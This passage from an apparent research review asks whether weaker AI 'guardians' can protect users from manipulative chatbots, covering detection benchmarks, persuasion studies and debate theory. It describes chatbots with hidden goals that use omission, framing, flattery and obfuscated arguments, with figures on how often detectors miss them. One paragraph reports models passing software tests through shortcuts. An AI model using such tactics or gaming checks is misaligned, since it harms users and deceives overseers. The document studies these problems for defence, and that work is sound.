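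A guardian without access to the seven facts can still suggest that the user ask about fees and exit charges, since funds usually have them. Mahmud and colleagues summarise an economic theory of why this helps. When evidence is easy to provide and easy to check, silence becomes suspicious. Sellers with low fees state them, so buyers assume that the others charge more. Sellers with moderate fees then state theirs too, to avoid being mistaken for those with the highest fees, and eventually only those with the highest fees have a reason to stay silent. This process, called unravelling, can fail when checking is difficult or evidence is sometimes unavailable, because silence may then be innocent.

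A direct question removes most innocent explanations for an omission. If the user asks about the fee, the chatbot has to disclose it, visibly avoid the question, or lie about a number that the guardian may be able to look up. Any of these is easier to deal with than the original omission.

A guardian can notice an omission and still misinterpret it. In an example from Mahmud and colleagues, an agent submitting an insurance claim reports a lab test but leaves out the patient's risk factors. The insurer's agent notices the omission but wrongly associates it with severe complaints, so it assesses the claim too favourably.

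The fund is also an unusually easy case because people broadly agree on what a buyer should know. Nobody has a standard list for someone deciding whether to leave a job. A more capable persuader may identify an important consideration that the guardian misses, and the guardian then can't suggest that the user ask about it.

### Do defences keep pace with persuasion?

Two essays written before chatbots were widely used considered how the balance between persuasion and defence might change as AI systems improve. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) expected both to improve gradually, with persuasion gaining somewhat. He expected people to become collectively worse at working out what is true, though not drastically. He compared this with the balance between weapons and armour, which has shifted back and forth over the centuries.

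He thinks persuaders might gain because they learn faster. People have learned to recognise old forms of propaganda, partly because propagandists used to get slow and unreliable information about what worked. An AI system can learn continually from millions of conversations.

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes (2021) argues that evolution should have left few easy ways for an untrusted stranger to change someone's important actions in a short conversation, because early humans who were easy to manipulate would have done badly. This argument is weaker for AI assistants, because many people already trust them. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants followed language models' advice 83% of the time and other people's advice 65% of the time. Barnes thought the larger danger would come from companions and assistants that people talked to for months.

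Barnes also explains why a persuader may be easier to train than a guardian. A company can train a persuader by paying people to talk to it and asking whether it changed their minds. At $20 an hour, $100 million buys 30 million ten-minute conversations. Training a system to give correct explanations requires experts who can check them. If the company relies on ordinary users' ratings instead, the system may learn to tell people what they want to hear. A guardian trained that way could learn to write notes that users like, whether or not it has found any manipulation.

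A persuader may have a harder task than the guardian in any one conversation, as intuition from computer science suggests, but it may also have much better data to learn from. A persuader selling an investment fund, for example, finds out within minutes whether someone bought it, while the guardian may never find out whether its warning was right. Developers can partly solve this problem by staging conversations in which they know the persuader's instructions, but they then train the guardian only on the kinds of manipulation they thought of.

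A reader who replied to Barnes's essay argued that the gap is widest in philosophy. Anyone can report whether a philosophical argument persuaded them, but people don't agree on what would make it correct. The same problem applies to many personal decisions. If a chatbot gradually convinces someone that ambition matters more than friendship, no expert can determine whether that conclusion is right or wrong.

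Barnes still thinks guardians could work if people adopt them early enough. She describes a possible "point of no return", after which whoever controls the most persuasive systems could also take over efforts to make AI truthful. If people already rely on trustworthy filters by then, those filters could protect them. She wants developers to start building tools now that can switch to better models as they arrive. Much of her argument is about whom users trust, and she doesn't establish how capable a filter has to be.

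So far, the evidence fits Kokotajlo's picture of gradual change better than a sudden collapse. AI systems lead expert debaters by only a few points, and simple warnings still help in some settings. But those experiments mostly used persuaders that didn't learn from their failures, so they provide little evidence about the faster learning that worried him.

### Which kinds of manipulation favour the guardian?

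The guardian has an advantage against false claims when it can find the truth. For example, it can check a fee quoted by a broker against the fund's documents without knowing how to sell funds. A claim such as "our analysts expect a strong year" is much harder to check because the broker holds the evidence, if there is any.

The guardian also has an advantage in detecting pressure, because a guilt trip or a flattering remark can work only if the user sees it, and the guardian sees it too. Avoiding such tactics may make the persuader less persuasive, since Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success. The guardian's main difficulty is that some pressure is honest, as when an offer really does close on Friday.

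Inconsistency is the closest thing to a certificate, because the guardian can put two of the chatbot's statements side by side and the user can see that they conflict without trusting the guardian's judgement. False positions can be hard to defend consistently, and some of the models that argued for wrong answers in Jones and colleagues' experiments had difficulty keeping their arguments coherent.

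Omission favours the persuader whenever it knows the subject better. Kokotajlo thought selective reporting was already a much bigger problem than fake news. Language models may not yet use omission much on its own. Jones and colleagues found only 51 conversations out of 3,563 that contained misleading but true statements and no false ones. But the count may be too low, because such statements are hard to identify. Also, a model arguing for the wrong answer to a physics question can hardly avoid saying something false, whereas a broker's chatbot easily can. In MixTalk, senders shifted between fabrication, exaggeration and omission as the receiver's ability to check claims changed, so a guardian that catches lies may face more omissions.

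Manipulative framing is hard to recognise because there may be no neutral version to compare it with. "The fund made money in eight of the last ten years" and "the fund lost money in two of the last ten years" are equally true, and an honest adviser has to choose one. When the decision is important, a guardian could give the user the other version, which only requires rephrasing a sentence. If it objected to every favourable frame, it would interrupt constantly.

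The persuader has the greatest advantage when it changes what someone wants slowly. Kokotajlo imagines a system that challenges people's objections to machine consciousness, changes the subject once they are flustered, and returns a week later with an argument for machine rights, which they are now more likely to accept. To notice this, a guardian would need a record of what the user valued before, and it would still have to decide whether the system had steered the user or the user had changed their mind independently. By that point the user may sincerely prefer the new view and see the guardian's warning as the manipulation.

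## How well do models detect manipulation, and does size matter?

A guardian has to detect manipulation before it can help anyone, and researchers can test this step without a user. They give a model a finished conversation, ask whether the conversation is manipulative, and compare the answer with a label they treat as the truth. The rates of misses and false alarms mean little on their own, because a model can avoid all misses by flagging every conversation, or all false alarms by flagging none.

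Much of this research builds on *MentalManip* (2024), a collection of film dialogue that human annotators labelled for manipulation. Newer datasets use conversations with chatbots, which are closer to what a guardian would read.

### What detectors catch and what they miss

In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) had language models write both sides of the dialogue. A simulated user faced one of eight kinds of decision, and an assistant had instructions either to help or to lead the user towards a worse choice. Those instructions determined each conversation's true label. In one conversation, the user wanted to report misconduct at work. The assistant praised the integrity of the user's father, warned that people who report misconduct can lose their prospects, and suggested a gentler course that would protect the user's career.

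The detector used intent-aware prompting, which asks a model to consider the speakers' intentions before judging whether the conversation is manipulative. It raised almost no false alarms but missed 73% of the malicious assistants on average. The study used Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o throughout, so the misses weren't due to a weak detector facing a much stronger persuader.

Many of the misses were due to the form of the question. When the researchers asked for a score from 0 to 10 instead of a yes or no, and set the threshold at 2, the miss rate dropped to 20%. So the models had often detected something suspicious in conversations they didn't call manipulative. The 20% may be optimistic, since a threshold of 2 worked best on these same conversations. A threshold that low would also normally cause more false alarms.

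Better manipulation was also harder to detect. Assistants that planned their approach first got lower manipulation scores, and simulated users gave in to them more often. These assistants agreed with the user at first and then gradually stressed the risks, while those without a plan tended to contradict the user's goal outright. This was a hackathon project with no human users, so the exact rates deserve little weight, but the pattern is bad news for guardians. More encouragingly, the average score rose from 5.6 to 6.6 after a second round of conversation. Detection worked best on financial decisions, perhaps because misleading claims about investments are relatively explicit.

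*ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) also used conversations written entirely by language models, but had people label them. The chatbot was told either to use a particular tactic, such as guilt-tripping or peer pressure, or only to be persuasive, or only to be helpful. Seven paid annotators reviewed 553 conversations and saw manipulation in 84% of those where the chatbot was told to use a tactic, 75% where it was told only to be persuasive, and 10% where it was told only to be helpful.

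Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best detector overall, but Contro and colleagues judged that even it was not robust enough for consumer products. Plain accuracy would be a misleading measure because, by the annotators' rates, between two-thirds and three-quarters of the conversations are manipulative. A program that called every conversation manipulative would be right that often while raising a false alarm about every honest one.

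Naming the tactic is much harder than noticing that something is wrong. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) compared several ways of prompting a model to name the tactics in the film dialogues. For denial, evasion, feigned innocence and rationalisation, every method missed between 86% and 98% of cases, and at least 74% of the labels it assigned were wrong. A short excerpt may not contain enough information to identify the tactic. Someone who feigns innocence sounds much like someone who is innocent, and telling them apart requires facts from outside the conversation.

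Some newer detectors have a narrower target. Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026) designed *HRGuard* to stop assistants from helping a user manipulate someone else, as in a romance scam. They scripted the user's side of 1,000 conversations, half for would-be manipulators and half for potential victims seeking help, and language models wrote the assistant's replies. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the assistant had given harmful help.

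Across the four models used to compare filters, about 41% of all conversations contained harmful help without a filter. That share averaged 27% to 40% with three general-purpose safety filters and about 2% with HRGuard. HRGuard scores each message against a checklist of warning signs and keeps a running total, 85% of which carries over to the next message. It steps in when one message scores at least 5 or the total reaches 6. If three messages score 3 each, the total goes from 3 to 5.55 to about 7.7, so HRGuard steps in at the third message even though no single message scored 5.

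A guardian could use the same method against slow manipulation. However, versions of HRGuard with and without the running total stepped in about equally often, so most of the improvement probably came from the specialised checklist. In the main tests, HRGuard was given each user's role and did not block victims. Without that information, it wrongly blocked 5.2% of victims with one model and 7.6% with another. Victims describing pressure use much the same words as people planning to apply it.

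### Do detectors flag the conversations that change minds?

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors' verdicts with changes in people's beliefs. In the study, 1,035 participants asked GPT-4o for everyday advice on subjects such as investing, loneliness and careers. In some conversations the model had a hidden goal, either harmful or benign, and in others it had none. Participants rated a relevant belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. GPT-4o then checked every transcript for manipulation, using detection prompts from four earlier research projects.

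The verdicts barely correlated with how far people's beliefs moved. Verdicts from the *MentalManip* prompt, for instance, had a correlation of −0.02 with the size of the change. Only a general rating of the conversation's persuasiveness clearly correlated with it, and that correlation was weak (0.14).

This doesn't show that the detectors were wrong, because a clumsy guilt trip is manipulative even if nobody falls for it, and honest advice can change someone's mind a great deal. But a guardian that relied on such prompts could warn users about tactics that weren't working and fail to warn them about subtle steering that was.

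The transcripts do give some indication of how much a participant's view changed. Shen and colleagues also asked four models to predict each participant's final rating from the transcript and the starting rating. The correlations between predicted and actual changes were 0.38 to 0.46, so the predictions accounted for at most about a fifth of the variation. GPT-4o's predictions were most accurate when the persuader had a harmful goal and personal information about the user. Shen and colleagues suggest that the steering was easier to see in those conversations. A guardian might therefore do better if it checked whether the user's view was moving, as well as whether the chatbot's language looked manipulative.

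### Do larger models detect better?

There is little evidence on size, and most of it suggests that larger detectors are only slightly better. In ChatbotManip, a detector built on BERT, a small language model from 2018, performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The BERT detector had an advantage, because it had trained on other conversations from the same dataset while Gemini saw no examples. The result shows that a small specialist model can roughly match a large general one on familiar kinds of manipulation. An unfamiliar trick might fool the specialist more easily.

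Larger models didn't always score higher in Shen and colleagues' prediction test either. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.44, while DeepSeek-V3.1, which has almost ten times as many parameters, scored 0.38. When the models were also given participants' personal profiles, the two scored almost the same.

There may still be a minimum size for reliable judgement. Tan and colleagues had other models redo GPT-4o-mini's final assessments. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found harmful help in 35% of the unfiltered conversations, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B found it in only 9%. The even smaller Llama 3.2 3B reported more harmful help in several of the filtered sets than in the unfiltered one, apparently because it misread refusals as assistance. But these could be faults of particular models, since Gemma 3 4B is hardly larger than Llama 3.2 3B and was one of the better guardians in Wachowiak and colleagues' simulations.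 Human annotators agreed only moderately about which replies were harmful, so they can't fully settle which judge was right.

Research on checking other kinds of work is more mixed. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) found that larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise. If manipulation works the same way, a guardian that stays the same size while persuaders grow will face manipulation that is harder to detect, without getting better at detecting it.

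*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) goes further and argues that, contrary to the usual intuition in computer science, checking has become harder than producing for AI systems that write software. The main reason it gives is that no check fully captures what the user wanted. Software tests cover only part of it, and a model in training learns to pass the tests without doing the work, for example by finding the original solution online. On three sets of programming tasks, the team reduced the rate of success through such shortcuts from 28.6% to 0.6% by screening the tasks for quality and monitoring the model's behaviour during training.

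A guardian's list of manipulative tactics is a similar stand-in for what the user cares about, and a persuader can avoid everything on the list while still working against the user. But the model learned the shortcuts because training rewarded it for passing those particular tests. An ordinary persuader hasn't been trained against a particular guardian, so the comparison is more worrying for one that can practise against its guardian.

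In the Qwen team's study, the larger model, Qwen-Max, wasn't clearly better than Qwen-Plus at judging whether a software test matched its written instructions. Qwen-Plus scored 76.3 out of 100 and Qwen-Max scored 75.0 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. Qwen-Plus took about 37 steps per task, compared with 24 for Qwen-Max, so it may have made up for its lower ability by doing more work. Giving Qwen-Max worked examples and the correct solution raised its score to 81.2, a bigger difference than the one between the two models.

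### Does a good persuader make a good detector?

A guardian that is worse at persuading could still be good at spotting persuasion if the two are separate skills. The closest test is a tournament in *AREG* (Sakhawat, Anonta and Fahim), in which leading models tried to talk each other out of money over several turns. The correlation between skill at taking money and skill at keeping it was only 0.33. Models were generally better at defending than at attacking, and asking for verification was a better defence than refusing outright.

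In Mahmud and colleagues' MixTalk game, good senders were often poor receivers. Both games measure whether a model resists persuasion aimed at itself, whereas a guardian has to protect a user. Still, neither result is a reason to choose a guardian for its skill as a persuader, or to rule out a model that lacks it.

Being good at a task may not protect a model from bad advice about it either. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six recent models advice from GPT-5, which had the right answer and instructions either to help or to mislead. One task was Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The models solved 67% of the puzzles alone. Their success rate rose by 18 percentage points with helpful advice and fell by 20 with misleading advice, although two of the six models didn't get worse.

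The damage was greater in three more realistic tasks, where the models had to find a safe download among sites carrying malware, choose the best offer on a marketplace that included a scam, or pick a secure software fix. They succeeded 71% of the time alone, 91% with good advice and 31% with bad advice. GPT-5 was older than the models it misled, so a persuader doesn't need to be more capable overall if it alone knows the answer.

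Models that did better on their own weren't significantly better at withstanding bad advice. The correlation was 0.28 across 18 combinations of model and task. With so few combinations, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.66, so skill might help more than this result suggests.

The models could usually recognise bad advice when the researchers asked them to evaluate it. On a scale from −1 (harmful to the goal) to 1 (ideal), they rated the ill-meaning adviser's recommendations −0.47 on average and the well-meaning adviser's 0.54. Gemini 3.6 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line, separated the two most clearly, and Claude Opus 4.8 least clearly. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models could judge the advice but trusted it too readily. That fits the earlier finding that a model can protect a user from persuasion that would have worked on the model itself.

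Robinson and colleagues used this to build a defence. One copy of the model works out which action the adviser recommends, another rates that action without seeing the adviser's argument, and a third chooses an action without any advice. A formula then combines the three answers. This raised success by 36 points when the advice was bad, twice as much as a simple warning that the advice might be manipulative, but reduced it by 17 points when the advice was good. In Sokoban, the warning did better because the models were worse at recognising a bad move.

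### Why benchmark scores may flatter a guardian

Researchers need examples that people can label, and those tend to be obvious. As Contro and colleagues explain, *MentalManip* found film excerpts partly by searching for key phrases, so a detector that knows the phrases has an advantage. Contro and colleagues instructed many of their chatbots to use a named tactic. A capable persuader doesn't need these phrases or tactics. For instance, the broker's chatbot can leave out the fee, which gives a detector no guilt, flattery or false urgency to find.

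Even experiments with real users can begin with manipulation that is too easy to spot. Smith and colleagues tested an early version of their manipulative chatbot on 12 people, who often recognised the manipulation without help because it was so blatant. The researchers made it subtler for the main study.

Human labels also limit what a benchmark can measure. If a manipulative message fools the annotators, they label it as honest, and the benchmark counts a correct detection as a false alarm. Labels based on the chatbot's instructions avoid this problem, but they can mark a conversation as manipulative when the chatbot wrote nothing manipulative. Contro and colleagues' annotators saw no manipulation in 16% of the conversations in which the chatbot had instructions to manipulate. Even if 16% of Pi and colleagues' malicious assistants also wrote nothing manipulative, and the detector passed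 all of those, it would still have missed about two-thirds of the rest.

In other ways, benchmarks may make guardians look worse than they are. They test whether a model can judge a fixed transcript, whereas a guardian can look up a fee or suggest a question without deciding whether the chatbot is manipulative. In Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment with people, Gemini 2.5 Flash more than halved the persuader's success, even though the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't detect manipulation reliably enough on ChatbotManip. But at least some of the persuaders in that experiment openly used guilt and peer pressure, which are among the tactics the benchmarks cover best.

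## What does debate theory prove about a weaker honest side?

Besides detecting manipulation, a guardian can help the user challenge it. Debate theory studies how much such a challenge helps a judge who couldn't settle the matter alone. Its main result for weaker guardians is that, under strict conditions, an honest side with limited computing power can beat a liar with unlimited computing power. The most important condition is that the honest side can work through the honest argument on its own.

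### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. In this zero-sum game, two debaters each state an answer and then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which of them gave the most true, useful information.

In one example, two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge favours Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which puts Alaska ahead. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and Bali leads again. The debate ends when one side expects that nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind.

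The debate follows a single line of argument because each side picks the reply it thinks is strongest, so the judge hears nothing about beaches, flight times or most other considerations. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii, she loses, since Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. Similarly, a novice can tell which of two Go champions won by counting the score, without understanding any of the moves.

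Irving and colleagues say the debate game works only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as a claim to test in each setting, and they ran one small test. Two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed, taking turns to reveal a total of six pixels to the judge, a simple image classifier. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels, while the honest program won 88.9% of the debates.

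The liar had to name its false digit at the start. When it could instead change its story as the pixels appeared, the honest program won only 74.4% of the time. This suggests that a guardian should get the persuader to commit to a specific claim early, for example by having the user ask "What will this cost me in total each year?" But the two programs were equally capable, so the test provides no evidence about a weaker honest side.

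### What perfect play assumes

Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem about an idealised version of the game, in which the judge is a fast, error-free computer program and both debaters play perfectly. Alone, this judge can answer only the questions in P. If one debater shows it evidence, it can also answer the questions in NP. Further rounds of replies let it handle harder questions, and with enough rounds it can settle every question in PSPACE, the questions a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time.

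The proof uses the fact that every question in PSPACE can take the form of a game. Alice should win on question *q* if she has a first statement *x*₀ such that, for every reply *x*₁, she has a second statement *x*₂, and so on, that leaves the judge *H* agreeing with her:

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

One such question is how many prime numbers have 300 digits or fewer. Alice gives a total and a separate count for each half of the range. If the counts add up to a wrong total, at least one of them must be wrong, and Bob picks out a wrong one. Alice then splits that half and gives a count for each part, and after about a thousand splits only one number remains. The judge only has to check that the counts add up and test whether that number is prime.

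But Bob has to know which half is wrong every time, and no computer could count that many primes. Perfect play here requires unlimited computing power on both sides, so the theorem covers a weak judge listening to two extremely strong debaters. It gives no guarantee when one debater is weaker than the other. Irving and colleagues warn that the debaters should be roughly matched, because one who is too strong may be able to lie in ways that the other can't refute. They could match the debaters by having a model debate a copy of itself, but a guardian can't choose its opponent.

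### An honest side with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the need for an all-powerful honest side. In the paper's model, debater A argues that the answer to a question is yes, debater B argues that it is no, and a judge decides. All three can consult human judgement, which the model treats as a black box that answers one simple question at a time. The debaters do this by predicting what a person would say, so only the judge's questions take up a real person's time.

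A set of rules for the debate has to meet two requirements, where *c* is a probability above one half and *s* is a probability below one half:

- **Completeness:** if the true answer is yes and A follows the rules, the judge says yes with probability at least *c*, whatever B does.
- **Soundness:** if the true answer is no and B follows the rules, the judge says yes with probability at most *s*, whatever A does.

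The dishonest side may use strategies that take unlimited computing time, while the honest side is limited to time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The debate is "doubly efficient" because the judge's work is also small.

Their first theorem covers any question that a computer, consulting human judgement where necessary, can answer in *T* steps using memory *S*. For every such question, there are rules under which the honest side always wins (*c* = 1 and *s* = 0). The honest side's work grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, and the judge's in proportion to *S* log *T*. The judge consults human judgement a fixed number of times, however long the argument is.

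The method is to keep halving the argument. Suppose the broker's chatbot claims that £10,000 in its fund would have grown to £13,000 after fees over the last 1,024 trading days, or about four years. Each step takes the previous day's balance, applies the day's return and deducts the day's fee. The guardian has done the same calculation and got £12,400. The user could check one of these steps but not all 1,024.

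The guardian has the user ask for the balance after day 512. The chatbot's answer of £11,200 matches the guardian's figure, so there must be a mistake later. The user then asks about day 768. The chatbot's figure is too high, so there must be a mistake between days 512 and 768. Each answer halves the stretch in dispute, so ten answers reduce it from 1,024 days to one. The user then has to check only whether that day's balance follows from the previous day's.

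Being cleverer doesn't help the chatbot defend a false final balance. Its argument starts from a balance everyone accepts, so at least one step in between must be wrong. The guardian can always choose a half that contains a wrong step, because it can compare each answer with its own figures. If the final balance is correct and the chatbot answers honestly, a dishonest guardian can't win either, because every step it could pick is correct. Longer arguments need few extra questions, since a million steps take 20 halvings and a billion take 30.

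Memory matters because the chatbot's answer at each halfway point has to include everything the later steps depend on. In this example, that is a single balance. If an argument had to track a thousand facts at once, the user would have to read all of them at every halving.

A second set of rules avoids this problem. A writes out the whole argument, B points to one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. Each debater can also question separate copies of the other, and because the copies can't communicate, it is harder for a liar to keep its story consistent. A guardian does something similar to B when it quotes one sentence from a sales pitch and explains what is wrong with it.

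People often disagree about individual steps, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a version of debate for uncertain judgements. Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Debater A leaves out one study and predicts that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in it. If debater B objects, the judge asks a number of people, and A wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. The honest side wins at least 60% of the time under these rules, and a majority vote over 101 independent debates would then be right about 98% of the time. The result holds only if small shifts in people's judgements can't greatly change the conclusion.

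The judge doesn't have to read much either. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted how many bits (single zeros or ones) of a debate the judge must see. For a calculation with *s* elementary operations, log₂ *s* + 3 bits are enough. With about a million operations, that is 23 bits: 20 to identify the operation the challenger disputes, and three for its two inputs and its output. They also proved that, for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits grows only logarithmically with the size of the input. Their model gives both debaters unlimited computing power, so the general result doesn't show how weak the honest side can be.

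### What the guardian, the user and the persuader have to do

Doubly-efficient debate provides the strongest formal support for a weaker guardian. The guardian must be capable enough to do the honest reasoning, but if it is, the guarantee holds however much more computing power the persuader has. A small model with a calculator and the fund's price history easily meets that requirement in the 1,024-day example. The same model may fall short if the question is whether the fund's tax treatment suits someone with income in two countries, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply.

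The user also has to judge single steps correctly. Because they rule on only one step, occasional mistakes don't add up over a long argument. But a liar can choose where to put the false step, and will prefer a place where the user is likely to misjudge it. Irving and colleagues worry about this too, because people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) leave open what happens when human judgement is wrong on some questions.

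Debate theory requires the persuader to follow the rules. In the debate, a chatbot that won't give the balance after day 512 loses, but outside it, a chatbot can say that short-term fluctuations don't matter and ask about the user's retirement plans instead. In the experiments by Wachowiak and colleagues, the guardian couldn't address the chatbot, so the user would have had to pass on all ten questions. Users could still adopt part of the rule by treating a refusal to answer as a reason to walk away.

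Researchers also designed these debates mainly for training AI systems, with the judge's verdicts as the reward. If lying always loses, a model trained this way should learn to be honest. A broker has no reason to train its chatbot this way, so the debate rules can help a guardian only during the conversation.

Finally, someone has to be able to write out an argument that people can check step by step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later essay on the same research, explains why this may be impractical. An AI system may reach an answer through shortcuts it learned in training that people can't follow. If writing out a checkable version squared the number of steps, an argument that took the system 100,000 steps would take ten billion.

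### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The liar can exploit the obvious solution of leaving most of the argument unwritten and expanding only the part in dispute, because the honest side then has no complete record to compare with the liar's.

Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither side can find. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false, because they have a good argument for a different answer, but they can only say that any particular step has a small chance of being wrong.

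They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes, which are extremely hard to recover from it. The honest debater says the number has smaller factors and cites a fast test showing it isn't prime. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors below *X* and none above it, and therefore none at all. At least one of those claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which without working out where the factors are. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the ranges, and almost every range anyone checks will contain no factor.

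Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably see through this example, because the two arguments look so different. In the physics debates, they found no reliable difference. In their recipe for an obfuscated argument, the debater starts with an answer to defend, whether or not it is true. The debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, then argues that the claim is true and supports the answer. The debater defends that claim in the same way, and so on. This takes little effort because the debater never has to know which claims are false.

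A chatbot selling a retirement plan could support its promise of a safe 15% a year with 40 plausible assumptions about inflation, tax and returns. The guardian may be able to rule out the promise but not identify which assumption is wrong. If only one is wrong and the guardian checks five at random, it has a 12.5% chance of finding it.

Honest arguments can look the same. When Barnes and Christiano mapped out two honest physics arguments, they had around 30 parts with less than half the argument expanded. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single part, which they consider unreasonable. A judge who was 99% sure of each of 30 independent parts would be only 74% sure that all of them were right. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only when an argument is short enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that it takes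 many flaws to overturn it.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a game in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. It has four steps:

1. The prover splits its claim into sub-claims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each sub-claim is true.
3. The prover picks a sub-claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether the estimate is too high or too low.
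4. They repeat this with the chosen sub-claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

After the start, the prover gains points only if it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's errors, and larger errors earn it more. Suppose the prover offers ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither side can identify it. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimate is ten percentage points too low. If the prover hides another flaw in the same way one level down, the error shrinks to about one point, so the prover gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw that it can't find either.

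But some honest arguments lose as well. An honest prover needs a "stable" argument: if each sub-claim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most *ρ* × *ε*, where *ρ* is a fairly small number. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to reverse that conclusion, so *ρ* = 4. The retirement plan needs all 40 of its assumptions to be true, so *ρ* = 40.

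If an honest prover can't find a stable argument for a true claim, the rules still reject the claim. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes says that the obfuscation problem therefore remains. She says a judge could always stay safe by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated, but she had wanted a way to recognise the honest ones. A guardian faces the same choice. It can sensibly advise a user not to buy a retirement plan that nobody can check, but the same rule could lead a patient to reject a correct diagnosis that rests on a long chain of evidence.

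The guardian would be the estimator in this game. The full version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), which fixes an error in the main theorem of an earlier draft, proves that an estimator can match the prover on average with "only slightly more compute" than the prover. The extra compute includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims at each level. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims but more than a billion for ten, so the increase is slight only when the prover splits its claim into very few parts.

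The estimator must also be able to use the prover's abilities. The proof constructs the estimator by playing the prover against itself, which a guardian can't do without a copy of the persuader's model. Irving says in the comments that the result won't hold if the prover is a stronger or very different model, because it requires that "B knows what A knows". So prover-estimator debate helps when two similar models argue, but its guarantee doesn't extend to a guardian much weaker than the persuader.

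### Checking a random sample

Robust arguments allow a simpler approach. In the game from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the challenger either picks a sub-claim at random or objects that the argument depends too heavily on individual sub-claims.

Suppose Alice says that a claim is true because two-thirds of the published papers support it, when in fact no more than half do. She must have misrepresented at least a sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of the ones she cites. Each random check of a cited paper therefore has at least a 25% chance of catching her, and sixteen independent checks would catch her about 99% of the time. But if she says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single error could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The rules let him win by pointing out that her argument is this fragile.

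Bob needs a way to choose which sub-claims to sample and a person who can judge the last one correctly, but he doesn't have to know which papers are bad. The guarantee holds for each individual question, whatever strategy Alice uses, and Bob doesn't have to adapt to her. This makes the method much more useful for a weak guardian than prover-estimator debate. If a chatbot claimed that two-thirds of independent reviewers recommend a fund, a guardian could use a version of the method by looking up a random selection of the reviews.

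The challenger's chance of catching a lie can fall quickly when claims rest on several layers of other claims. If *ρ* is 4 at each of five layers, the challenger might catch a lie only once in 1,024 attempts (4⁵). Li and colleagues also prove that no set of rules can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, making no assumptions about how people judge.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) remove the second debater, so that one strong, untrusted prover has to convince a much weaker verifier. They object that debate relies on two AI systems of equal ability, one of which is truthful. The objection about equal ability applies less to doubly-efficient debate, where the honest side can have far less computing power than its opponent.

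The verifier questions the prover about its record of the judgements behind a conclusion and checks a few of them. This works when the conclusion would stay the same even if a small share of those judgements were wrong. For example, if more than 1% would have to be false to change the conclusion, and that many are, a random check of 300 would find a false one about 95% of the time. The verifier also has to confirm that the prover asked the right questions, which is harder when some questions depend on the answers to earlier ones. The prover then has to send checksums first, which are short codes calculated from its record, so that it can't freely change the record later. Some versions are secure even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

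Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no such method can work for every computation. If a conclusion depends on every judgement being right, the verifier has to check them all. Their approach also needs the prover to supply a formal proof. The guardian could be very weak, but the broker would have to build a chatbot that supplies these proofs.

### Limited patience and true facts

We can conclude little from the strongest guarantees about a debate in which the judge stops listening before the argument is finished. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study this in a simple model where two debaters take turns revealing true facts and the judge stops listening after a fixed number of turns.

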